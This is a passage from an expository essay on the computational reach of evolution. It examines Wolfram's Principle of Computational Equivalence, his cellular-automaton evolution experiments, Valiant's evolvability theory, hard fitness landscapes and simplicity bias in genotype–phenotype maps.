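This can be reconciled with his 2002 claim that humans are "no more sophisticated" than many simple programs if the two claims describe different levels. Wolfram says most neural activity resembles other processes in nature, with many parts each doing their own thing, and that conscious thought is a thin thread drawn from it. Neural firing could then be as sophisticated as the weather, while decisions come from a weaker, more specialised process.

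The resolution preserves the idea of a better mind, since minds can differ in how well they do a brain's particular job, and a bigger brain might do it better than ours. But the Principle of Computational Equivalence is then irrelevant to the argument, because whether such minds exist depends on how brains and learning systems work, not on the universality of rule 110.

### Systems between simple and universal

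Logicians have a more technical objection. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every case of it correctly. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops. To compare two undecidable problems, logicians imagine an oracle, a subroutine that always answers one of them correctly, and ask whether a program could use it to solve the other. Two problems have the same Turing degree if an oracle for either one would let a program solve the other. The halting problem is the hardest of the semi-decidable problems, those for which a program can confirm every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no".

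In 1956 Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently showed that some semi-decidable problems are undecidable even though an oracle for them wouldn't solve the halting problem. Their method builds two lists of numbers in stages. Whenever a program seems about to predict one list correctly, even by consulting the other, the procedure adds a number to make it wrong. Both lists are therefore undecidable, and neither can be computed from the other. An oracle for one list can't solve the halting problem, because it could then solve every semi-decidable problem, including the other list.

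In *CA and Intermediate Degrees* (2004), Klaus Sutner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, extended the result to cellular automata. He showed that for every semi-decidable problem there is a cellular automaton whose long-run behaviour has the same degree of difficulty. So some automata have behaviour that is neither simple nor universal, and there are infinitely many degrees of difficulty between the two.

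The principle's wording, "almost all", allows exceptions, but Wolfram doesn't rely on that. In Wolfram Science's *Intermediate degrees*, he replies that the result depends on looking only at what counts as the system's output. The Friedberg and Muchnik construction contains universal components, since the procedure has to run every possible program.

In a 2009 talk, *Cellular Automata, Decidability and Phasespace*, Sutner conceded that his objection "may sound like sour grapes" but argued that it raises a serious problem. The Friedberg and Muchnik procedure produces two lists at once, and together they are as hard as the halting problem. To get something of intermediate difficulty, one has to hide part of what the procedure does. Sutner also noted that every undecidable semi-decidable problem that has arisen naturally in mathematics has turned out to be as hard as the halting problem.

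Sutner then tried to make Wolfram's reply precise. He defined a computational process as a cellular automaton together with a starting row, and added an observer that can look at every row but has too little memory to do any difficult computing of its own. A process is universal if some observer can extract an output as hard as the halting problem. It is intermediate if observers can extract undecidable outputs but none that hard. The known ways of constructing intermediate problems all seemed to give universal processes, and he conjectured that no intermediate process exists.

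Wolfram's principle survives under this definition, at least provisionally. But the reply shifts the focus from what a system produces to what happens inside it, and a mind's abilities depend on what it produces. A system with a universal component inside it may be useless to anyone who can see only its output. Sutner also mentioned a possible natural exception, which he called "a wild speculation". Work by Stephen Simpson suggested that natural intermediate problems, including one based on randomness, appear under a different way of comparing difficulty, and Sutner wondered whether rule 30 might be an example.

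### Whether anyone can test it

Critics also say the principle is too vague to test. *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence*, a critique on a personal website, notes that Wolfram states it only in words, but acknowledges that the same is true of the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that Turing machines can compute anything a step-by-step procedure can. A contributor to a logicians' mailing list, in *Mathematical results related to the heuristic Principle of Computational Equivalence*, guessed that the main difficulty would be defining "not obviously simple" precisely.

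The comparison with the Church–Turing thesis helps Wolfram only up to a point. That thesis would fail if someone found a procedure that people could follow but no Turing machine could carry out. But if a complicated-looking automaton turned out not to be universal, a defender of Wolfram's principle could say that the automaton had been simple all along or was one of the rare exceptions.

Wolfram has named one prediction of the principle that could have failed. In *Simple Turing Machines, Universality, Encodings, etc* (2007), he said the principle implies that universality should be possible in systems with very simple rules, and he presented the search for small universal Turing machines as a test of this. Cook's proof is a success for the prediction. But the claim that universality is possible in simple systems is much weaker than the claim that it holds for almost all systems that aren't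 obviously simple.

Sutner proved that no program can decide in general whether a cellular automaton is universal, and that this problem is far harder than the halting problem. The stronger statement is therefore difficult to test, since every rule may need its own proof, as rule 110 did. Sutner also pointed out that Wolfram's evidence comes from very small systems, because no one can search larger ones systematically. In 2009 he still listed it as an open problem whether the principle holds for the 256 elementary rules.

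Wolfram expects limited versions of the principle to accumulate over the decades, until it comes to seem "almost obvious". For now, it's a conjecture supported by a few proven examples. Proofs show that simple systems can be universal, but the claim that the weather matches a brain in computational sophistication depends on the unproven part of the principle.

### What universality leaves out

Even if the principle is true, systems that are equal in Wolfram's sense can differ in important ways. Cotler and colleagues designed a universal cellular automaton in which nothing can reproduce in any interesting way. It contains moving heads like those of Turing machines, and each head marks the cells it passes with an arrow. A head halts if it comes close to another head or reaches a cell that another head has marked. Each head can run any program within its own territory, but it can't pass information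 to a neighbour, so no pattern can produce an unlimited number of working copies of itself, and evolution can't occur.

Universality also leaves out efficiency. The physicist David Deutsch argues from universality that humans can understand anything that has an explanation, but it doesn't follow that they could do so within a lifetime. Computer scientists usually treat a problem as practical if the time to solve it grows polynomially with the size of the input, and as impractical if it grows exponentially. The two encodings for rule 110 computed the same things, but one took polynomial time and the other took exponential time.

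Quantum computing suggests that there may be efficient kinds of computation that organisms don't use. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in a fraction of a second. Recovering the primes from the product is called factoring, and all published methods for doing it on ordinary computers are so slow that widely used encryption systems rely on its difficulty. Trying every divisor would take up to about 10^300 divisions. Much better methods exist, but their running time still grows faster than any polynomial in the number of digits.

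In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method for factoring numbers on a quantum computer in polynomial time. It turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. For instance, 21 can be factored using the powers of 2. Dividing them by 21 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, which then repeat, so the pattern has length six. Raising 2 to half that length gives 2³, or 8. The numbers on either side of 8 are 7 and 9, which share the factors 7 and 3 with 21.

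An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find the length of the pattern, which can be enormous for a large number. A quantum computer can hold a superposition, a combination of many values at once, and compute the remainders for all of them in one pass. Reading the result gives only one outcome, so the machine can't list the remainders. Shor's method makes the contributions of wrong lengths cancel out, so the outcome very probably reveals the right one. With standard arithmetic, doubling the number of digits multiplies the work by only about eight.

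Rule 110 could also factor any number, given enough time, and it could simulate the quantum computer. A quantum computer therefore can't compute any function that ordinary machines can't, and Wolfram's principle would rank it level with rule 110. But the most direct simulation tracks a separate number for every combination of values. For 300 quantum bits, that means 2^300 numbers, more than all the matter in the observable universe could store, by Lloyd's estimate. The quantum computer's advantage is speed, and even that assumes ordinary computers can't factor quickly, which nobody has proved.

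No organism is known to use anything like Shor's algorithm. Kurian's group observed superradiance, a quantum effect, in protein fibres, but producing a quantum effect falls far short of running a quantum algorithm. If evolution has missed quantum computing, that matters more than missing another arbitrary function, because quantum computing is a physical resource that could make some tasks practical for the first time.

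The known exponential gains from quantum computing apply to a small set of problems with special structure, such as factoring. For a search with no structure to exploit, a quantum computer can at best reduce the number of steps to roughly the square root. Finding one particular nine-input function among 10^154 would still take about 10^77 steps, far more than the highest estimate of all the operations life has ever performed.

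## Wolfram's experiments with evolving programs

Between 2024 and 2026, Wolfram ran experiments on how far evolution can get in spaces of simple programs when each small change must produce a program that survives. These experiments are his most direct reason for thinking that evolved computations are a special subset of all computations, as well as a small one.

### How a rule evolves

In his May 2024 model, Wolfram treats a cellular automaton rule as an organism's genotype and the pattern it produces as the phenotype, the organism's visible form. The rule works like an elementary one, but each cell is white, red or blue, so its table has 27 entries instead of eight. Wolfram fixes one entry so that empty space stays empty. Each of the other 26 can take three values, giving 3^26 rules, or about 2.5 trillion.

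Every pattern grows from a single red cell in a white row. Its fitness is its lifetime, the number of steps before only white cells remain. A pattern that never dies out counts as a failure, which Wolfram compares to a tumour. Evolution starts from the null rule, in which every entry is white and the red cell vanishes at once. It then repeats three steps:

1. Change one randomly chosen entry to one of the two other colours. There are 52 possible mutations.
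2. Run the new rule from a single red cell.
3. Keep the mutation if the pattern lives at least as long as before, but not forever. Otherwise, undo it.

Suppose the first mutation makes a lone red cell turn blue. A lone blue cell still turns white, so the pattern dies one step later than before, and the procedure keeps the mutation. If the mutation had made the red cell stay red, the pattern would have lasted forever, and the procedure would have rejected the mutation.

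Many accepted mutations are neutral, meaning they leave fitness unchanged. They often alter entries in the rule that the current pattern never uses. In one evolved rule, the pattern used 18 of the 26 entries. The other eight could take any values, so 3^8, or 6,561, different rules gave the same pattern. A later mutation can bring several unused entries into use at once. When Wolfram accepted only mutations that lengthened the pattern's life, evolution stopped after one improvement.

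Wolfram's runs reached lifetimes such as 51, 107, 162 and 723 steps. The lifetime stayed level for long periods and then jumped, often after a single mutation. He likens this to punctuated equilibrium, the pattern of long stability interrupted by sudden change that some biologists see in the fossil record. In 100 runs with different random mutations, he saw no sign that evolution had become permanently stuck.

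Deciding whether a pattern will eventually die out resembles the halting problem, so the experiments need a cut-off. A pattern that seems to run forever may only be slow to die out. Wolfram found one three-colour pattern that died after 10,863 steps, with no earlier sign that it would.

### What evolution reaches and what it misses

In smaller spaces, Wolfram could run every rule and compare the results with what evolution can reach. His *Foundations of Biological Evolution* (Wolfram Institute, December 2024) maps every possible path through several of these spaces. The table combines these results with those from May. In a symmetric rule, mirror-image combinations of cells have the same outcome.

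| Rule space | Number of rules | Longest lifetime found | Finite patterns that evolution can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two colours, five-cell neighbourhood, symmetric | 524,288 | 65 | 75 of 77 |
| Two colours, five-cell neighbourhood, all rules | about 2 billion | 308 | about 2,400 of 3,137, but only from a special starting rule |
| Three colours, three-cell neighbourhood, symmetric | about 129 million | 2,194 | all but 6 of 14,778 |
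| Three colours, three-cell neighbourhood, all rules | about 2.5 trillion | 10,863 | too many rules to check |

In the second space, evolution can't leave the null rule. After one mutation, a lone black cell can produce at most one black cell in the next row, and if it produces one, the same happens in every later row. Wolfram therefore started from a rule with two black entries. In the symmetric version, one mutation can change two mirror-image entries together, so a single black cell can produce two and evolution can begin.

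The December results also show that evolution can get stuck. Of the roughly 2,400 patterns it can reach in the second space, 984 are dead ends, from which no series of acceptable mutations leads to a longer lifetime. Some of these dead ends have very short lifetimes. A random series of mutations has about a one in 14,000 chance of ending at the pattern that lives for 308 steps. So although evolution can in principle reach most of the patterns, any single history misses nearly all of them.

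Exact goals are harder to reach than open-ended ones. When Wolfram asked for a lifetime of exactly 50 steps, most three-colour runs got stuck close to 50, even though many three-colour rules last exactly 50 steps. With four colours there are about 10^38 rules, and most runs succeeded. The larger space was easier to search because each rule had more neighbours to try.

An experiment on a two-dimensional grid supports this point more strongly. With two colours and a nine-cell neighbourhood, each rule is one of about 10^154 nine-input Boolean functions, too many to test one by one. Yet evolution easily found rules with long, finite lifetimes. Evolution can therefore reach a goal after testing almost none of the possible rules, if enough rules meet the goal and mutations lead towards them.

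Wolfram explains evolution's success partly by the number of mutations available. Because the patterns are computationally irreducible, he argues, the fitness of neighbouring rules varies almost as if at random, so at least one mutation is likely to increase fitness. Evolution should find it after a number of tries comparable to the number of entries in the rule, whereas exhaustive search takes exponentially longer as entries are added. He also argues that the goals are simple. An organism has to live long enough or grow tall enough, but it doesn't have to carry out one particular irreducible computation.

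The appeal to randomness is incomplete. Wolfram also ran his procedure on a two-dimensional grid of random fitness values, where it usually got stuck after a short distance. Adding dimensions helped, but he acknowledges that a landscape also needs enough regularity for the search to find its high points. He doesn't prove that irreducible systems have the right mixture of randomness and regularity. He says the tools to determine which goals evolution can reach don't yet exist, though theorems on the limits of selection address part of that question.

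Wolfram concludes that evolution still has "infinitely further" to go, because for any lifetime, some larger program produces a pattern that lives longer. This is a good argument that the space of possible computation is far larger than what evolution has explored, but a longer-lived pattern isn't necessarily better at anything else. Evolution may also be unable to find the programs that run longest before halting. One Turing machine with three states and three colours halts only after about 10^17 steps, and Wolfram doesn't know whether evolution could reach machines like it, partly because measuring their fitness would take so long.

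### Simple goals and the rulial ensemble

In the Wolfram Institute's *What's Special about Life?* (November 2025), Wolfram asked what rules that evolved to achieve a goal have in common. He calls the set of such rules the rulial ensemble. The idea comes from statistical mechanics, where physicists derive the properties of a gas by averaging over all possible arrangements of its molecules. Wolfram wants to average over rules in the same way, but only those that selection has kept.

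Wolfram's main experiments used four-colour rules. After 50 steps from a single cell, a pattern can be 101 cells wide. In one experiment, the goal was a final row with equal blocks of red, blue and yellow, and the procedure kept any mutation that didn't increase the number of wrong cells. One run got the row exactly right after about 4,000 mutations, but only a small fraction of runs did so within 10,000.

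Wolfram measures how hard a sequence is for evolution to reach by its mutational complexity, the typical number of mutations needed to find a rule that generates it. He took the median over many runs and allowed some errors, for example up to 20 wrong cells. Sequences with short descriptions, such as a few solid blocks, tended to have low mutational complexity. The values depend on the type of rule, the starting point and the number of errors allowed, so they measure a goal's difficulty only for a particular system. Most values stayed similar when he allowed several mutations at a time.

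Most goals are impossible to reach in this system. There are about 6 × 10^60 four-colour rows of 101 cells, so even if every rule produced a different row, the rules could produce only about one in 10^22 of them.

Evolution also misses many rows that some rule does produce. Wolfram picked rules at random, used their final rows as targets and ran evolution to find any rule that gave the same row. It succeeded when the original pattern was simple, but when the pattern was complicated, many cells were still wrong after 10,000 steps. This separates mutational complexity from Kolmogorov complexity. A four-colour rule takes 128 bits to write down and a row of 101 cells takes 202, so all the targets, including those evolution failed to reach, had shorter descriptions than a typical row.

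The successful rules tended to produce patterns with repeated motifs and partly separate regions, with irregular behaviour confined to patches. Wolfram calls this mechanoidal behaviour, because people can at least partly describe it as a mechanism. He argues that an irreducible process, left to itself, has no reason to end in a simple result. A rule that reaches a simple goal must confine the irregularity, and it can do that only by using pockets of reducibility, which people recognise as mechanisms. If so, evolution towards any simple goal should produce rules of this kind.

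Wolfram tested this with a standard data-compression program, which shrinks regular patterns a lot and random ones hardly at all. In compressibility, most of the evolved patterns fell between the simplest and the most disordered patterns from randomly chosen rules. During a typical run, the compressed size rose as the patterns became irregular, then fell as evolution approached the goal.

Another test required equal numbers of all four colours in the final row. Many solutions had the right numbers only at step 50, and changing one cell ruined them. When Wolfram also required the rules to withstand small disturbances, the exact solutions he found were usually simple.

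These results don't show that evolution causes the regularity. Wolfram compared evolved rules with random rules, most of which presumably don't meet the goal. A fairer comparison would be with all the rules that do. He could make that comparison for lifetime in the two-colour space, where an exhaustive search showed that every pattern living much beyond 100 steps was intricate. He concluded that the goal itself required this complexity, whatever route evolution took. The same may be true of mechanisms, in which case an engineer or an AI searching for the same goal would find the same kind of rules, and evolved computation would be no more special than other useful computation.

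The argument is also in tension with the December 2024 post, where the Wolfram Institute described long-lived evolved rules as behaving in "essentially computationally irreducible ways". The Institute partly resolves this in its later post, which reports that a lifetime of exactly 50 steps is too loose a goal to remove the irregularity, while stricter goals remove more of it.

But Wolfram describes biological fitness as a coarse goal, which makes it more like a pattern's lifetime than an exact row of colours. His evidence for mechanisms is therefore weakest for the goals most like biological ones. He suggests that life shows so much mechanism because it has been through so much evolution, yet the longest-lived patterns in his earlier experiments were also mostly intricate.

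### When fitness depends on rivals

Fitness in nature depends partly on what other organisms do. In *Games between Programs*, Wolfram (2026) tested whether competition favours complexity. Two programs each choose repeatedly between two actions. When their actions match, the first program gains a point and the second loses one, and the reverse happens when they differ.

The simplest players were finite state machines. Such a machine has a fixed number of internal states, each with its own action, and the opponent's last move determines the next state. There are 22 distinct machines with two states and 956 with three. When Wolfram played all the three-state machines against each other, he found no strong link between a machine's score and the complexity of its behaviour.

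When the players were cellular automata, the highest scorers tended to behave more simply. *Games between programs*, a note to Wolfram's 2002 book, had reported much the same for the 256 elementary rules. Simple players can still produce complicated contests, as in one match between two rules that behave simply on their own. The moves never settled into a visible cycle, and the winner was still unclear after 500 steps.

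Larger programs did better in the matching game. The best two-state machine averaged 0.15 points a move against other two-state machines, and the best three-state machine averaged 0.59 against the same opponents. Mutation and selection produced a ten-state machine that beat all 22 two-state machines by settling into different groups of states for different opponents. It also averaged 0.60 against the 956 three-state machines, although it lost to some.

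A machine's size mattered less in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Against two-state opponents, the best average payoff rose only from -0.87 for machines with two states to -0.73 for machines with ten.

These results weaken the case for a general link between selection and any particular kind of behaviour. Wolfram thinks programs that win systematically usually exploit a pocket of reducibility, which fits his argument about simple goals. In other matches, both programs behave in complicated ways and one happens to win.

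Wolfram also let two four-state machines evolve against each other, mutating them in turn and keeping any change that didn't lower the mutated machine's score. The lead passed back and forth. In 2024 he had argued that competition would always drive evolution forward, because a lineage that stops improving will lose out. This experiment can't test that claim, since the machines couldn't gain states and any match must start repeating within 16 moves. A commenter on the post pointed to earlier work by Kristian Lindgren, in which strategies for the prisoner's dilemma evolved to become increasingly complex.

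### Populations, energy and other omissions

Most of Wolfram's experiments follow a single lineage. In the May 2024 work, he also tried populations of up to 50 rules that exchanged parts of their tables, as in sexual reproduction, and saw no substantial difference from mutation alone.

An independent experiment did find that the organisation of a population matters. *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution* (Houghton, 2025) used the same three-colour rules in a population of 100. Two versions of the experiment divided the population into 25 groups of four. At each generation, offspring of the fittest group replaced the least fit group. In the breeding version, a group's fitness was the sum of its members' lifetimes. In the cooperative version, it was the lifetime of the longest-lived member, so one long-lived rule protected the other three.

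After 5,000 generations, the best rule in the population had a median lifetime of 40 steps with mutation alone, 48.5 with breeding, and 149 with cooperation. Houghton attributes the longer lifetimes under cooperation to greater diversity. In a typical breeding run, 97 of the 100 rules ended with the same lifetime, compared with 29 in a typical cooperative run.

Houghton tested ten million random rules and found that about 0.14% lived longer than 40 steps, while rules that lived longer than 149 were about 29 times rarer. Each of his schemes produced about 20,000 new rules. A random sample of that size would include about 28 rules that lived longer than 40 steps and, on average, one that lived longer than 149. So mutation and selection alone did worse than random sampling, and the cooperative scheme did only about as well. This makes long life in this space a poor test of evolution's power.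 Selection should help more with exact goals, such as producing one particular row of 101 cells, because random rules would rarely come close.

In the December 2024 experiments, Wolfram simulated a changing environment by steadily raising the target ratio of a pattern's width to its height over 5,000 mutations. Some patterns became common for a while and then died out, often abruptly, but the average ratio never followed the target closely. A higher mutation rate helped only somewhat. This environment is a single number that the experimenter controls, whereas organisms alter their own surroundings and those of their rivals.

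Reproduction is built into the model, so the experiments can't explain how it arose. The patterns develop from a single cell, but without any chemistry. The genome's size is fixed during a run, so a lineage can't duplicate a gene and use the copy for something new.

Wolfram concedes many of these omissions, but replies that the missing details can't be essential to plateaus, branching lineages and complicated forms, because the model produces these features without them. But other mechanisms could produce the same features, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that computational irreducibility causes them in living things.

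Biologists appear to have published little criticism of the model or support for it. Wolfram published the May 2024 work in his own journal in 2025. Houghton, of the University of Bristol, finds the model useful as a demanding test but cautions that its parts don't correspond straightforwardly to biological evolution.

Wolfram's experiments leave out energy. A pattern that runs for 10,000 steps is fitter than one that runs for ten, with no penalty for the extra computation. An organism has to power every operation from the energy it takes in, so selection can favour a computation that uses less energy over a more sophisticated one that does the same job slightly better.

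## What theory says evolution can and cannot find

Wolfram's experiments show what selection found in a few small rule spaces. Theorems can cover every possible genetic code and every kind of mutation at once, but only with a simplified model of selection.

### Valiant's model

The best-developed theory comes from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, whose *Evolvability* (2009) treats evolution as a restricted form of learning. He asked which functions selection could reach with a realistic population and number of generations, and without any very unlikely events.

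Suppose an organism receives n signals, each of them on or off. A signal might be whether a cell is currently making a certain protein. For every combination of signals there is a best response, such as making another protein or not making it. Valiant calls the complete set of best responses the ideal function. The organism's genes encode the function it actually has, in some representation such as a regulatory stretch of DNA. Its performance is the share of situations in which it responds correctly minus the share in which it responds wrongly:

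Perf(r) = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x)

Here f(x) is the ideal response to situation x and r(x) is the organism's response, both written as +1 or -1, and D(x) is the probability that the situation arises. A perfect organism scores 1, and one that responds at random scores about 0.

Each generation has three steps:

1. Mutation produces a limited number of variants of the current function.
2. Each variant meets a random sample of situations and receives its average score.
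3. If any variants beat the current function by a set margin, one of them replaces it. If none do, a variant with roughly the same score may replace it, which is a neutral mutation.

A class of functions is evolvable if, for some representation and mutation procedure, this process can start from any point and, with high probability, get as close as desired to any function in the class. The numbers of variants, sampled situations and generations must grow at most polynomially with n and the required accuracy.

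In the model, selection depends only on an organism's average score across situations, not on which ones it got wrong. Mutation, however, can be any efficient randomised procedure. Proofs that a class can't evolve are therefore strong, because they cover point mutations, copied genes and changes far more sophisticated than any DNA undergoes. A proof that a class can evolve is weaker evidence about biology, since it may rely on mutations that no real genome could produce.

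### Why a conjunction can evolve and parity can't

A conjunction is a function that gives "yes" only when every signal on its list is on. A parity function gives "yes" when an odd number of the signals on its list are on. Suppose the correct list is signals 1, 2 and 3, and all combinations of signals are equally common. The table gives the scores of organisms with different lists. An organism with an empty list always responds "yes" in the conjunction column and "no" in the parity column.

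| Signals on the organism's list | Score if the goal is a conjunction | Score if the goal is parity |
|---|---|---|
| none | -0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |

For the conjunction, every row improves on the one above. Even the irrelevant signal 4 helps at first, because it stops the organism from responding all the time. Once the list includes all the right signals, dropping signal 4 is the only change that helps. Valiant proved that this works in general when all combinations of signals are equally common. If each mutation adds, drops or swaps one signal, there are about n² variants to test, and the number of generations grows only slightly faster than n.

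But a number that grows polynomially can still be very large. Valiant's proof uses a sample of about (n/ε)^6 situations, where n is the number of signals and ε is the permitted error. For 100 signals and an error of 1%, that is about 10^24 situations for each variant in each generation. The proof shows only that this many are enough, so evolution may need far fewer.

For parity, every wrong list scores exactly zero. An organism that leaves out only signal 3 is right whenever signal 3 is off and wrong whenever it is on, so its successes and failures cancel. Selection therefore cannot favor one wrong list over another, and the exact list has to arise by chance mutation. With 200 signals, there are about 10^60 possible lists.

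A different representation doesn't help. For any yes-or-no function, the squares of its correlations with all possible parity functions add up to 1. A candidate can therefore have a correlation of 0.01 or more with at most 10,000 of them. If selection can't detect smaller correlations, each test rules out at most 10,000 of the 10^60 possibilities, and covering them all would take about 10^56 tests. By comparison, Dryden and colleagues estimate that life has tried at most about 4 × 10^43 protein sequences.

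Parity is nevertheless easy to compute. A circuit with 199 XOR gates can do it for 200 signals. So evolution can fail to find a function that is easy to build and simple to describe, which is more interesting than its failure to find the arbitrary functions covered by counting arguments. Valiant accepts that parity may seem biologically unnatural and says his theory predicts this.

In *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, Fidalgo and Ye (2025) simulated the model with up to 50 signals and 1,000 sampled situations per generation. Conjunctions evolved and parity didn't, as the theory predicts. Neutral mutations were essential for crossing stretches where no variant did better. Performance fell sharply at intermediate sizes such as 10 signals, which the scoring may partly explain. If a conjunction uses five of 10 signals, an organism that never responds scores 0.94, just below the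 0.95 needed for success. If the conjunction uses 10 of 20 signals, the same organism scores 0.998, which counts as success. Success with many signals is therefore weak evidence that an organism has found the right list of signals.

### What feedback selection needs

In 2008 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proved that Valiant's model matches a known type of learning, which uses correlational statistical queries. In each query, the learner proposes a function and receives an estimate of how well it correlates with the target, averaged over all situations, but never sees individual cases. The evolvable classes are exactly those that can be learned with a polynomial number of these queries. Feldman summarises the result in *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2011).

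One direction of the proof is straightforward. An organism's performance is itself an average correlation, so a learner can imitate evolution by querying performance scores. The other direction requires mutation procedures designed so that the survival of particular mutants reveals the answers to the learner's queries. Feldman's procedures relied on selection tolerating small losses of performance, which he calls "somewhat unnatural". *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) proved that the equivalence still holds when the total loss is limited, and when the ideal function changes gradually.

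What can evolve depends on the feedback. My table assumes that all combinations of signals are equally common, and Feldman proved that conjunctions can't evolve under every possible distribution if each response is either right or wrong. They can if organisms give graded responses and the penalty is the square of the error. Feldman points out that most genes can produce varying amounts of protein, which makes graded feedback biologically plausible. Parity can't evolve even then, because selection still works only from averages.

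Valiant's theorems also cover only one stage of evolution, with one ideal function. Over several stages, new functions can use the outputs of old ones as signals. For example, the parity of two signals combines two small conjunctions: "1 but not 2" or "2 but not 1". A lineage could build the parity of 200 signals by repeating this step 199 times, provided that every intermediate function benefited the organism. Valiant calls this "evolvable target pursuit" and argues that it can produce circuits of any complexity.

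Whether evolution finds a particular computation depends on whether past environments happened to reward the steps towards it, and that history cannot be derived from a theorem. Valiant suggests that organisms consist of many small modules because each stage of evolution can add only a limited kind of function.

### Peaks that take too long to reach

*Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) showed that a population may not soon reach a local peak, a genotype that no single mutation can improve, even on an unchanging fitness landscape. Biologists had long assumed that populations would reach a peak quickly under these conditions. The delay is caused by epistasis, meaning that a mutation's effect depends on the organism's other genes.

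Take three genes that are each 0 or 1, and suppose fitness rises along this path, while the three remaining genotypes have very low fitness:

```
000 → 001 → 011 → 111 → 110
```

The peak at 110 is only two mutations from the start, but both direct routes begin with a harmful mutation, so the lineage has to switch the third gene on and later off. The longest detours of this type grow exponentially with the number of genes.

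Kaznatcheev calls a landscape hard if finding a local peak takes infeasibly long. Some hard landscapes have only one peak, so a population can keep improving, without ever getting stuck, and still not reach it in a feasible time. *Steepest ascent can be exponential in bounded treewidth problems* (2019) gives examples for populations that always take the best available mutation, a common model of large populations with low mutation rates. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) describes landscapes where every uphill route from certain starting points is exponentially long.

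A computer may do no better than evolution at finding local fitness peaks. Finding even one is thought to be intractable in general for all algorithms, including those that don't climb step by step, even when genes interact only in pairs. The claim rests on an unproved conjecture in complexity theory that most researchers believe. If it is right, some improvements that evolution has missed are also beyond the reach of engineers.

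These are worst cases, though, and living things may rarely face them. Kaznatcheev proposes candidates for hard landscapes, from single genes to animals for which learning carries a fitness penalty, but how common such landscapes are in nature remains an open empirical question. If they are common, evolution could keep making organisms fitter indefinitely in a constant environment. But fitter organisms needn't be more capable, just as Wolfram's longer-lived patterns needn't be.

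### Searching from scratch and starting again nearby

In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues asked how long evolution takes to discover a new function rather than improve an old one. In their basic model, a sequence written in a four-letter alphabet performs the function if it is close enough to an ideal sequence. All other sequences are equally fit, so the sequence drifts at random among them.

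Drift tends to lead away from the target. Suppose 600 letters out of 1,000 are wrong. A random mutation spoils one of the 400 correct letters 40% of the time. It fixes a wrong letter only 20% of the time, because it hits a wrong letter 60% of the time and just one in three possible replacements is right. The two effects balance when three quarters of the letters are wrong, which is also the average for random sequences.

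If the function requires a closer match than that, the expected search time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Even a target that allows 500 wrong letters out of 1,000 includes only about one in 10^64 random sequences. Bacteria that divided every 20 minutes for 3.5 billion years would have gone through fewer than 10^14 generations. Chatterjee and colleagues also proved that a polynomial number of independent populations searching in parallel wouldn't solve the problem if they all started far from the target. Recombination, the mixing of genetic material from different individuals, speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to the sequence's length.

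Their solution is a "regeneration process", in which gene duplication or some other genome rearrangement keeps producing new sequences a few mutations from the target. Most of these drift away from the target, but new ones replace them. If each new copy has 1,000 letters, two of them wrong, the chance that its next two mutations fix both is about one in 4.5 million, so the probability that at least one of 20 million copies succeeds is about 99%. For a fixed number of wrong letters, the number of copies required grows only polynomially with sequence length.

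In *A critique of Chatterjee et al* (2014), the biologist Claus Wilke described the paper as a convoluted way of making "tired, trivial, and maybe even tautological arguments". He has a point, because an unguided search is obviously slow, and the regeneration process works only because the model starts each new copy next to the target. The exponential result also assumes that selection gives little or no help over most of the distance to the target, while Valiant's conjunctions evolve because selection helps at every step.

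The calculation still implies that new functions should usually lie close to sequences that life already has, unless they are so common that random sequences often contain them. David Bartel and Jack Szostak, for example, isolated a new ribozyme, an RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction, from a pool of random sequences. Chatterjee and colleagues mention this case but doubt that the approach can work for long sequences in general.

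### Why mutations tend to produce simple forms

Selection can choose only among the forms that mutation offers, and mutation doesn't offer all of them equally often. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived an approximate upper limit on the probability that a random genotype produces a particular phenotype x:

P(x) ≤ 2^(-aK(x)-b)

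K(x) is an estimate of the phenotype's Kolmogorov complexity, usually obtained by data compression. The constants a and b depend on how genotypes produce phenotypes but not on x. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit, so 20 extra bits lower it by a factor of about a million.

This is because a simple form leaves most of the genotype free to vary. If 20 bits of a 100-bit genome are enough to specify a form, the other 80 can take any values, so 2^80 genomes produce it. If a form needs 60 specific bits, only 2^40 genomes produce it, about a trillion times fewer. The argument works only if the rules that turn genotypes into phenotypes are fairly simple and there are many more genotypes than phenotypes. The formula gives only an upper limit, so some simple forms may be rare.

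Dingle and colleagues found this bias in the way RNA molecules fold. Johnston and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, found it again in RNA, as well as in protein complexes and a model of a gene network. In protein complexes, which are clusters of bound proteins, simplicity often takes the form of symmetry. One type of contact, repeated six times, can hold together a ring of six identical proteins, whereas an irregular cluster needs several different contacts. Selection may also favour symmetrical complexes, so their abundance in nature may not be entirely due to mutation. The gene network model avoids this ambiguity because its networks can be sampled without selection.

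Simplicity bias gives some support to the claim that the space of possible computation far exceeds what evolution has explored, since it implies that evolution's small sample of possible forms includes few complex ones. But complex forms aren't necessarily more capable. A random tangle of neurons, for example, is more complex in this sense than an orderly circuit. Trained artificial neural networks show a similar bias toward simplicity.

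The bias concerns what mutation produces, which isn't the same as what selection can reach. For example, a short recipe and a 200-bit list are enough to describe a parity function of 200 signals, while a typical function of that many signals needs a table with 2^200 entries. Selection still can't find an unknown parity function from average scores, even though parity functions are among the simplest there are.

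### Genotype networks

In *The Origins of Evolutionary Innovations* (2011), the evolutionary biologist Andreas Wagner gives a reason to think evolution reaches further than hill climbing would. He describes genotype networks, which are large sets of genotypes that produce the same phenotype and are connected by single mutations. A population can spread through such a network without losing fitness, and different parts of the network are one mutation away from different phenotypes.

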